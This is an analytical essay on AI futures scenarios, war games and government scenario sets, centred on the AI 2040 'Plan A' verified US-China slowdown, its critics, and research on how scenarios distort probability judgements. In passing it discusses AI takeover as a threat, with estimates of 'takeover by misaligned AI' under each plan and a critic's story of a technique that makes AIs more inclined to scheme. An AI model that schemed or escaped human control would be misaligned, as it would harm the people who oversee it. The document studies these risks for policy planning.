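Some patterns recurred across games. The Chinese government and Chinese company teams spent most of their turns planning together, though nobody had told them to, and American companies usually sided with the US government. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the side about to lose attacked to stop the other from finishing. Chips were the main motive for China's moves on Taiwan in about a third of the most recent games. In almost every game, facilitators offered teams the option of delaying deployment because of immediate safety concerns, and no team ever took it. Good outcomes nearly always required rivals to coordinate.

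The players portrayed China's government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, and the companies as more irresponsible than either government. Over the years, the facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states.

However, the game records what its players think the parties would do. Twenty-one games took place in the UK, seven in the United States and one in Singapore, and eight were entirely online. None were listed in China. Many players felt more comfortable portraying Western leaders than Chinese ones. Even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, so their portrayals of Chinese leaders deserve at least as much caution.

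Some of the lessons also come from the game's rules. The facilitators report that governments react too slowly, but they had designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They had also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, to challenge the players' assumptions, although the real pace turned out closer to the game's than to their own estimates. In early versions, teams that had neither advanced AI nor the power to regulate it made little difference to the outcome, so the later game has no team for India or the EU. It also has no team for start-ups, which turned out to build many of the leading models. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and that the facilitators who drew the lessons had also designed the game. The two Chinese teams merged without any rule calling for it, so their merger is better evidence than the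 governments' slow reactions, but it is evidence about how players who were mostly Western see China.

### Scenario sets for governments

In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which advises Canada's prime minister, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 security officials, researchers and people from industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe their preparation for it in *AI National Security Scenarios*. They considered five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control over AI, and three possibilities for the number of developers at the frontier (many, a few or only one), then chose five of the 30 possible combinations.

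In one of the five scenarios, AI stalls at about its current level, and in another it advances quickly but stops short of human ability in a few key areas. Superintelligence exists by 2030 in the other three. In the first of these, two or more parties each control a superintelligence, in the second a single party controls one, and in the third nobody can control it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota preferred extreme futures because these are harder to handle and governments tend to neglect them. They consider it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, but they included two scenarios where this happens because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. We therefore can't infer the probability of superintelligence from its presence in three of the five scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 per cent chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five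 years would oblige governments to prepare.

Their third variable is the number of developers, whatever their country, so the single party in control could be American or Chinese, or a private company. They list many factors that they mostly left out or assumed, including how fast people adopt AI, public attitudes, relations between the major powers, pandemics and trade crises. They invite readers to vary these.

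The British set went through more rounds of selection. For a first version in 2023, officials defined five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. They eliminated the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining 13. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) makes the effect on jobs a sixth uncertainty and scores each scenario from one to five on all six. The office rewrote every scenario and added a more hopeful one, "Augmented Growth", to balance risks with opportunities.

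British officials need to know whom their country will depend on, and the roles of the United States and China change from one scenario to the next. In "Open Frontier", progress slows and China becomes the leading supplier of AI outside the United States and Europe, which creates new dependencies but reduces those on the United States. In "Transformation Economy", progress is faster, profits flow mostly overseas and Britain becomes more dependent on the United States. In "Take-Off", the United States controls access to the best systems, China is close behind, and both neglect safety in the race. An official who read only one of these scenarios would be misled about how the office sees either country.

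The office left out any response by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against each future. The job losses in "Transformation Economy" therefore show what could happen in Britain in 2030 if the government did not respond, and are not an official forecast. The office does not say how likely each scenario is. It also warns that it generally assumed more capable AI would be more widely used, which might not be true if laws, costs or public distrust held back adoption.

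Other sets differ in whether they make national success part of the design. In *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), the OECD sorts futures only by whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and considers all four plausible. Anthropic's paper on 2028 has two scenarios, both about which side leads. RAND sorted eight futures by how centralised the development of human-level AI is and by how the United States fares, so each one describes the outcome for the United States but not necessarily for any other country.

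## What a scenario can show

The British government and the OECD published their scenarios without probabilities, so officials cannot learn from them which future to expect. A scenario can still show that a combination of events is coherent, that a plan has a gap, that people have overlooked a question, or that a policy works in several different futures. Readers can check all of these without waiting to see what happens.

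### Whether events fit together

A single scenario in which two things happen together is enough to refute the common claim that they cannot, as long as every step in it is possible. For example, the Centre for Future Generations has a rule against combining a state-backed arms race with AI that cannot speed up AI research. Suppose that in 2027 the leading American and Chinese laboratories tell their governments that AI will soon do most of the research. Each government spends $20 billion racing to get there first, but by 2029 it is clear that the AI systems are poor researchers and have not sped up the work.

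The story can refute the rule without being likely, and it gives no reason to think that it is likely. But every step must be possible, and a smooth narrative can hide an impossible one. Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, made this objection to *AI 2040: Plan A*, arguing that it is easy to design a scenario that favours a chosen outcome and that a lot of detail can create a false sense of coherence. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that coherent scenarios are very difficult to write. It says that, while drafting, the team often had ideas they liked, found that these contradicted another part of the plan, and had to choose between the two.

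Writing a scenario at length exposes contradictions within the text, such as a treaty signed in March that relies on equipment nobody builds until June. It does not expose conflicts with facts the writers never considered. If American property law would block a step and no one on the team knew this, the story would read just as smoothly. A claim that a scenario is coherent is therefore more credible once experts in the relevant subjects have tried to refute it.

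### Gaps in a plan

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone who recommends an AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published it in October 2025 and predicts that many proposals will fail this test. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that no government or company could do better for itself by acting differently, given what the others are doing.

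The post lists six weaknesses that the exercise can expose. Some proposals are "applause lights", or appeals to values that nobody opposes. For example, someone may call for the democratic, multinational development of AGI with no idea who would vote on what. Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. Governments have responded to earlier waves of automation with retraining, but if AI can do all office work, and AI researchers soon solve robotics as well, the scenario would have no jobs left to retrain people for.

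A third weakness is a goal whose consequences nobody has worked out. The post's example is beating China to AGI. The pseudonymous writer Gwern asks, "Then what?" Suppose that the United States gets there first and shows off its AGI, and that Xi Jinping declares a national emergency and has a Chinese equivalent within a year. During that year the American government could try to cripple Chinese projects by hacking them, lobby the United Nations to ban rival systems, sell China a licence, or do nothing and enjoy the economic growth. These choices lead to very different outcomes, and someone who says only that America must win has not picked one. If the answer is to spend the year making AI safe, people can at least argue about how much safety work can be done in that time.

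Proposals can also fail because the people making them forget incentives. Countries that were racing the day before they signed a safety agreement will probably look for ways out of it. Other proposals may miss the main problem. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold and may be misaligned, while its Chinese competitor is two months behind. A law making developers pay for damage they cause would hardly affect what the company does next. The AI Futures Project concedes that supporters of such a law may be more worried about criminals misusing AI, in which case the two sides need to discuss which future is more plausible.

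The remaining weakness is inconsistency, which the team illustrates with an example from its own work. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The authors then realised that a robust agreement would be far harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme to an earlier part of the story, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American effort to develop Covid vaccines. The discovery also changed what they wanted real governments to do. This is good evidence that the method can work, because the authors had good reason to want their pause to succeed and found out for themselves that it would not.

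Some checks need no new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if countries let them into data centres. But cameras and counts mainly show where the chips are. To enforce a pause, each side must also know whether the other is using its chips to train a new model or just to run an old one.

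Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The AI Futures Project compares the test to requiring a building firm to submit blueprints with its bid, which helps the client reject unrealistic bids but doesn't oblige the client to accept a realistic one. The project also warns that writers may become too confident in a story because they have worked it out in detail, and that readers may get stuck arguing about unimportant details. One commenter on the post doubted the equilibrium test, saying that President Trump's tariffs and export controls seemed to come from ego or whim rather than national interest. The project does allow for leaders who act against their own interests, but it wants the writer to explain why they do.

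### Questions nobody had asked

In one of the war games the team played while writing *AI 2027*, a player suggested having the AIs design a better polygraph. Kokotajlo told Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that the team had not been thinking about lie detectors until then, but that a better one seemed possible once AIs slightly more capable than humans were doing research at 50 times human speed.

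A reliable lie detector had large effects on the game. When the American and Chinese presidents negotiated an arms-control treaty, advisers on both sides asked how they could know that the other would keep to it. The device could make the treaty possible, because each country could question the other's leaders every day about whether they knew of any violation. Anyone who wanted to cheat would have to do it without the chain of command noticing. The American president also used the device to test officials' loyalty. Many failed, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

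Kokotajlo had a similar experience with an unpublished scenario he wrote while working at OpenAI. He noticed that once one company was clearly ahead, the companies a few months behind would have a new reason to demand safety rules and transparency. A question raised by a scenario remains useful even if nothing else in the scenario comes true. For example, a government planning for verification can ask scientists now whether AI could detect lies reliably, and what protection people would need against its use.

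Playing through a scenario can raise questions, but it doesn't answer them. The players assumed that the device worked, and nobody has shown that it would. The questions also depend on who is playing. People who have lived under a secret police might have started by asking who could refuse the test. The team's contest for competing scenarios could have widened the range of questions, but Kokotajlo told Sun that it attracted only about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality.

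### *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published the scenario for which it had drafted the pause. The launch post, *AI 2040*, describes the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one "plausible enough to aim for". It is the largest prescriptive scenario about AI so far, with a main text of 90 pages and more than a dozen supplements. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) goes through its timeline and estimates in detail.

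In the story, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 if governments did nothing. In 2029 the American president proposes a joint slowdown, and China accepts. Chinese leaders already worry about lost jobs, social disruption and AI that nobody controls, and about what the United States might do to them if it got superintelligence first. Neither government trusts the other, so the plan has to work even if both try to cheat.

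Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the basic mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. They then locate existing chips by checking manufacturers' customer records and looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. Finally, they move all the chips into licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. During the first year they also halt all new training runs. Companies can keep running their existing models, and each side installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training new ones.

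Development restarts in 2030 under four principles. Regulators slow it down whenever they are not confident about safety. Companies publish nearly all their AI research, but customers' queries stay private. As a result, companies in many countries can catch up with the leaders. Progress comes mainly from bigger data centres instead of better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm. In 2035 the countries stop at AI that matches the best human experts and spend the next five years making AI trustworthy before they move carefully towards superintelligence.

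The plan also includes a threat, "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each country's centres are within easy reach of the rival's army. If the deal collapsed, the Americans and Canadians would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them first. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. A country that broke the agreement would therefore lose much of its own computing power.

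Estimates differ slightly on what share of the world's chips the two governments could find. Alexander writes that the team expects 98.5 per cent of existing chips to be traced. In the scenario, each side is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent. In an interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), Kokotajlo likewise put about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power in large data centres that countries could declare. The scenario's figures imply a world total equivalent to about 280 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, so 1 per cent is equivalent to 2.8 million H100s and 1.5 per cent to 4.2 million. The team calculates that a secret project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement can therefore work even if some chips stay hidden, provided it achieves its purpose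 within that decade.

The authors don't expect any of this to happen. A supplement by Lifland compares the plan with less cooperative ones, which all start in early 2029. The first two columns below give his estimates of what would follow if the United States attempted each plan. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of the chance that it will happen.

| Plan | No takeover by misaligned AI | A great future | Chance that it happens |
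|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's projects and use the lead for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows down by itself | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo gave a slightly higher range, 5 to 20 per cent, for Plan A or something like it. All five authors think the race is the most likely of these plans.

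The 42 per cent estimate assumes that the world adopts Plan A, a condition that is easy to leave out. Hamamoto first reported it as the team's estimate of its chance of success and later corrected this. Combining it with the authors' odds that the plan happens gives a probability of only about 1 to 6 per cent that the world adopts Plan A and enjoys a great future. Lifland also says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers, only in the conclusion that Plan A is much better than B, C or D.

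Even after the countries adopt the plan, it may not last. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that AI 2040's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6 per cent a year, and an agreement made in 2029 would be slightly more likely than not to fail before 2040. Alexander mentions two discouraging precedents. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades but expired completely in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

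Some critics object to the scenario's economics. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, for example, considers its real GDP growth of about 50 per cent in 2032 close to "science fantasy". The agreement could still work with much slower growth, although it would be much harder to find the money to compensate people who lose their jobs.

Another critic responded to Plan A with a scenario. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, a reader wrote a short story about regulation under the plan. An Indian company publishes a new training technique without enough detail for others to reproduce it, and its lenient regulator approves. The American regulator has 200 staff, a quarter of whom joined because they care about an ocean data centre that is harming fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have apparently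 copied the technique. Months later there are signs that the technique makes AIs more inclined to scheme, but the president is busy with a war in the Middle East. The reader thinks that governments could slow progress in algorithms by no more than a factor of two in this way, and would prefer them to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, because physical objects are easier to control. A member of the project's team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that it would give a secret project a bigger advantage. The story shows that Plan A needs dozens of governments to notice subtle technical changes and act on them quickly, though it does not show that regulators would fail to do so.

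### What a recommendation may take for granted

Friedman, who writes a newsletter, argues more basically that if a policy can work only after a major political change, a scenario that just assumes the change does not test the policy. He accepts that both countries have reason to fear uncontrolled AI, but a shared fear does not settle who keeps the lead, who sees the research or who inspects buildings with military uses. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. There may be no terms both would accept, however good the inspections are.

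Friedman makes a similar argument about what governments can do. In the scenario, an American president quickly gets laboratories, data centres and foreign inspectors to cooperate, but Congress controls the money, companies can go to court and a treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct industry more easily but is poorly suited to independent audits and to honest disclosure about military work. In his view, Plan A gives each country the strengths of both. The agreement must account for about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power in roughly three years, although important parts of the verification work have not started or are behind schedule, according to the project's own assessment.

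The team has not responded to Friedman directly, but its standard reply, that Plan A is a recommendation, answers part of his objection. An adviser can assume that the recipient will follow the advice, just as a doctor can describe what a drug will do if the patient takes it, even if most patients don't. The team is advising American policymakers, so it can assume a president who wants an agreement, and the low odds in its table are no argument against the advice.

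This defence does not extend to everyone else. The authors treat adopting the plan as the recommendation and its effects as predictions. How Congress, the courts, the companies and the Chinese government would act is therefore a prediction, and Friedman is entitled to ask for evidence. Alexander describes the premise as America making only good choices while other countries behave naturally, but "America" includes many people the president does not control. In their reply to Krier, the authors said they wished they had separated description from recommendation better, and called the problem inherent to the format. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the same confusion among the common objections.

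The authors argue that agreeing would serve China's interests, rather than just stipulating that it would agree. They reason that China is losing the race and that the status quo will look worse to its leaders as American AI improves. But Friedman points out that Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control. The argument also depends on the American lead. If Chinese laboratories caught up before 2029, an enforced tie would offer Beijing much less.

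Since publication, Kokotajlo has moved towards a plan that needs less agreement at the start. He told Rodriguez that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely follows American progress and would slow if American progress did. That depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown, a question that tilmanr and Schaeffer raised. Friedman also wants to begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections, and would treat Plan A as a distant end point.

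An author can also treat political will as uncertain. Greenblatt (2025) did this in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, before he co-wrote *AI 2040*. His Plan A requires strong international cooperation and provides ten years for safety work. With less political will, the US government might secure one to three years, or a leading company might use its own lead of two to nine months. In the worst situation he describes in detail, a small team inside a company gets limited computing power and little support. People can prepare for all of these situations without assuming that a future president will be wise.

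### Policies that hold up in several futures

A policy is robust if its results are acceptable in every future that planners consider plausible, even if another policy would do better in one of them. The AI Futures Project's post on scenario scrutiny recommends looking for such policies, because an author's best guess about the future may still be unlikely. Plan A does well in some futures and badly in others.

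Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives one reason. During the slowdown the world keeps building data centres, so if the agreement breaks down, the race restarts with far more computing power. The version on LessWrong estimates that AI would improve 25 times faster after a breakdown in 2033 and about 600 times faster after one in 2040. A burst of progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. Forethought argues that this does little harm if AI was almost certain to kill everyone anyway. But if the risk was only 10 per cent, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented any sudden burst of progress, a failed Plan A could make things much worse. The threat to destroy data centres is meant to prevent this. Friedman thinks it could instead tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm.

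AI might also progress slowly. Alexander writes that if AI leads only to a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters". A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that it could matter, because people who expect AI to develop like a normal technology recommend quite different preparations.

The table below compares three policies for the United States in four futures. The probabilities and scores are invented. Scores range from 0 for a disaster to 10 for an excellent result.

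| Policy | AI progress slows (40%) | Fast progress, AI easy to control (20%) | Fast progress, AI hard to control, China will negotiate (15%) | Fast progress, AI hard to control, China refuses (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ahead | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Seek a full pause now | 3 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Develop verification first, then decide | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Someone who plans only for the most likely future, in which progress slows, will race ahead, because racing scores 9 there. Racing is also the best policy if AI is easy to control, so it has a 60 per cent chance of being the right choice. But in the other two futures it is nearly disastrous. Developing verification first is never the best policy in the first three columns, but it never scores below 4. Its probability-weighted average is 6.25, compared with 5.8 for racing and 3.85 for seeking a pause now.

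The robust policy does not always have the highest average score. If the chance that progress slows rose above about 51 per cent, and the other three futures kept their relative odds, racing would have the highest average. A government might still choose verification because it could not accept a score of 1, but it would then be accepting a lower average in return for safety, as people do when they buy insurance.

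Published policy lists often aim for this kind of robustness. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* asks companies to disclose more about how far they have automated their own research, which would be useful whether progress was fast or slow. The American think tank IFP wants intelligence agencies to develop their own means of monitoring AI computing power, which would help in most futures. It also wants tighter controls on chips to extend the American lead. This is a less certain choice, because Sullivan and Feldman expect such controls to help less if progress levels off and breakthroughs are easy to copy.

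A claim of robustness covers only the futures that someone chose to put in the table, and the scores are that person's judgements. Krier, for example, fears that a state with the power to monitor AI research and shut down computing could use that power for repression. Plan A replies that the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and that Plan A's monitoring would let the public and foreign governments see this too. A planner who shared Krier's fear would add a fifth future, in which a government turns the monitoring against its own citizens. Verification might score no better in that future than racing does when AI is hard to control.

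## Why a scenario is weak evidence of how likely something is

To choose between policies that do well in different futures, a government needs some idea of how likely each future is. Scenarios are a poor guide to this, because a story in which every step seems likely also seems likely as a whole, even though it usually isn't. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent.

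| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Even if each step in a scenario has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a scenario with 20 steps will probably be wrong somewhere. Most scenarios about AI have many more than 20 steps.

This arithmetic gives the probability of one path to an outcome, not the probability of the outcome itself. A story might end with the United States and China signing an arms-control treaty, but they could also sign one after a different accident, under different presidents or for reasons nobody has thought of. The probability of a treaty is the sum of the probabilities of all these paths, so it can be high even if each path is improbable.

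Critics of scenarios can also misuse the multiplication of probabilities. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination could fail. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each, which multiplies to about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be well above 50 per cent. Someone can make the same mistake by listing ten things that must go wrong before AI causes a catastrophe, giving each a modest probability, and multiplying them to get a reassuringly small number.

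### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Adding a detail to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, because every future that matches the longer version also matches the shorter one. Yet people often judge a detailed combination of events more probable than one of the events alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), which includes several experiments about forecasts.

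In one of their simpler problems, 115 students read about a Mr F., whom a health survey had picked at random from the men of British Columbia. They had to say whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second cannot be more probable, but 58 per cent chose it. When the question combined Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., the share fell to 29 per cent. Apparently, the link between age and heart attacks had made the combination seem more probable.

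Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Another group of students read about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the likelihood of several findings that a police investigation might reach. Half saw the statement that he had killed an employee. The others saw that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. Only 23 per cent of the first group ranked the killing as more likely than drug addiction, against 50 per cent of the second, although a killing for one particular reason cannot be more likely than a killing for any reason. A scenario about a rival country can easily lead readers into the same error. "China blockades Taiwan" may seem less likely to a reader than "China blockades Taiwan to stop America from finishing its superintelligence".

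Tversky and Kahneman then tested forecasts directly by asking 245 students in April 1982 about events in 1983. Some students estimated the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and others estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers) were 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the flood caused by an earthquake.

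Professionals did no better in a similar experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their jobs. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations that year. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent, and the second's was 0.47 per cent. Similarly, the average estimate for a 30 per cent drop in American oil consumption was 0.22 per cent, but it was 0.36 per cent for the same drop together with a sharp rise in oil prices.

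Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than to judge how likely both are. If an invasion of Poland had a 1 per cent chance, and a break in relations was 50 per cent likely after an invasion, the chance of both was only 0.5 per cent. But readers think of the 50 per cent and drop the "if", which raises their estimate of the chance of both.

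The Istanbul result also has a more innocent explanation. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Perhaps the people who saw only the suspension never thought of Poland, and would have raised their estimates if reminded of it. In that case their estimates were too low, and the scenario helped. Both explanations are probably right for some people. But readers whose estimates rise after reading a scenario can't easily tell whether they learned of a possibility they had neglected or just read a vivid description of a familiar one.

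The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected more generally that many such biases disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. When people are asked how many of 100 men have had a heart attack, and how many of the 100 have had one and are over 55, they can more easily see that the second group lies inside the first. Tversky and Kahneman also found that changes in wording reduced the error. This suggests that readers of a scenario could reduce it by asking in how many of 100 futures like ours the whole story would happen. But scenario writers rarely put the question that way, so someone reading a gripping story may still make the error.

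Even a reader who never commits the conjunction fallacy may overestimate a plan's chance of success. Success is easy to narrate because it follows one sequence of likely steps, whereas the plan can fail in hundreds of ways that are each unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging by scenarios therefore favours success over an equally probable failure. They still thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible.

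### What imagining a future does to people's estimates

A story can make an event seem more likely even when it identifies no new causes. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates, those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a 1978 paper, Carroll attributed this to availability, the tendency to judge an event more probable when it comes to mind easily.

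Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, tried scenario exercises on experts, hoping that considering several futures would correct their overconfidence. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In exercises on the future of Canada and of Japan, participants gave probabilities for a few broad outcomes, such as Quebec leaving Canada, and then worked through more specific ways each could come about. This led them to raise their probabilities for one outcome after another. Only one of the outcomes could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the total was considerably higher.

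The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, inflated their estimates more than the hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea. Yet foxes forecast better in the rest of his study. They could imagine how almost any scenario might come true, so they gave too much weight to dramatic changes, while hedgehogs dismissed stories that did not fit their theory. Willingness to take scenarios seriously, which their writers encourage, is therefore not enough to protect a reader from overestimating how likely they are.

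The same thing can happen with sets of scenarios about AI. A reader who judges the nine scenarios from Convergence Analysis one at a time, and gives each a probability of about 20 per cent, has assigned a total of about 180 per cent. Estimating all nine together, with a tenth entry for everything else, would make the error obvious.

Later research on whether scenario planning reduces overconfidence has had mixed results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, who worked with Shell's planners, reported that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building scenarios, a sign of less overconfidence. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found in 1996 that people who had read scenarios became more confident in their forecasts, although conflicting scenarios also led them to give wider ranges. In a 2015 paper, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues studied freight transport experts who used scenarios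 to judge long-term investments. The experts' confidence did not generally fall, but they came to prefer more flexible investments.

These results support scenario planning less than its practitioners usually claim. The studies also mostly measured how confident people were, not how often they were right. A more flexible investment may still be worth having, in which case scenarios can improve a decision without improving anyone's estimate of the future. That is roughly what Wack thought they were for.

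### Whether to attach probabilities

If stories distort people's estimates, an author could print probabilities next to the story. The 2022 LessWrong post that assumes an American lead gives none. Its author could not think of a rigorous way to quantify the trajectories, and noted that the probabilities would not add up to one because the chart omits some branches. The author offered to work out rough ranges if readers found the framework useful.

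The missing branches are a small obstacle, since a box marked "anything else" would let the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. The lack of a rigorous method is more serious. No one has a record of past races to build human-level AI from which to calculate frequencies, so any number would be the author's opinion. The post still gives such opinions in words, calling an American success without a fight a "high-probability case" and considering it "more likely" that a race would continue than that the loser would accept defeat. A reader could take "high-probability" to mean 30 per cent or 80. In that trajectory, China issues a threat, the United States ignores it, and China then backs down without trying to steal the technology. If each of these three steps had an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before, the trajectory would have a 51 per cent chance, which may or may not be close to what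 the author meant.

Climate scientists had the same argument two decades earlier. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. Climate models using these scenarios projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees by 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that people deciding how much to spend on prevention need to know how likely warming of 5.8 degrees is. He warned that if experts did not estimate this, people who knew less would, perhaps by treating every scenario as equally likely.

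Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had led much of the work on the scenarios, replied that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated observation, while emissions depend on what societies choose to do. We cannot rerun history to measure how often humanity gives up coal. They feared that people would put too much trust in experts' guesses and overlook how uncertain the future was.

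Both sides had a point, and the history of a later scenario supports Schneider. Around 2011, researchers prepared four new pathways for climate models. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches in 2100. It combines a large population, slow technical progress and heavy use of coal, and its developers placed it near the upper end of what other studies had projected without climate policy. It was also the only one of the four with no such policy, so "no new policy" and "RCP8.5" began to look like the same thing. Modellers had reason to use it often, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. Many papers and news reports then called it "business as usual", and readers took it for the future to expect if governments did nothing more.

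In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this in *Nature*. They pointed out that RCP8.5 would require coal use to increase about fivefold by the end of the century, which had become increasingly implausible, and asked for estimates of how likely the pathways were. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year on the grounds that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched it to within about 1 per cent. That is true but is weak evidence about emissions in 2100, because the four pathways are close together in their early years and diverge later.

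When the scenarios came without probabilities, readers supplied their own and treated the most dramatic pathway as the most likely. AI scenarios are just as easy to misread in this way. If a think tank publishes five futures and journalists remember only one, it will probably not be the one where progress slows down.

Grübler and Nakićenović's objection still matters when an author chooses what to estimate. A probability for an entire detailed path is useless because it is bound to be tiny. Probabilities for broad outcomes, or probabilities conditional on a decision, are more helpful. Lifland's estimates for Plan A and its rivals are conditional, which separates the government's choice from what would follow. An author can also give a range, or report how much several people disagree.

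In "A Better Crystal Ball", a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to test such estimates against events. They think scenario planners ask important questions but never find out whether they were right, whereas forecasters can be scored but tend to ask narrow questions about the next few months. They suggest writing several scenarios first, then finding short-term questions whose answers would differ between them. Many forecasters answer these questions, and planners track which scenario the forecasts support.

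In an invented example, Chinese laboratories catch up with American ones by 2029 in one scenario and fall further behind in the other. A suitable question is whether CAISI will find a Chinese model less than three months behind the frontier by the end of 2027. In this example, the chance of a yes is 60 per cent if China is catching up and 20 per cent if it is falling behind. Someone who initially gives the catching-up scenario a 40 per cent chance should raise it to 67 per cent if the answer is yes, because 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and 0.24 is two thirds of the total. If the answer is no, they should lower it to 25 per cent by the same calculation.

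The annual AI Digest survey does something similar. Epoch AI says the survey helps track an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automating AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and then to danger. The method works less well for questions such as whether a government would bomb a rival's data centres, because few events in 2027 would be strong evidence either way. The 60 and 20 per cent are also judgements, and an author who chooses them badly will draw the wrong conclusion even if the question is answered correctly.

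### How earlier AI scenarios have scored

Kokotajlo's August 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", came out more than a year before ChatGPT. According to Astral Codex Ten, someone who missed the date could have mistaken it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. A vivid story can create that impression, so counting the scenario's correct and incorrect predictions is more useful.

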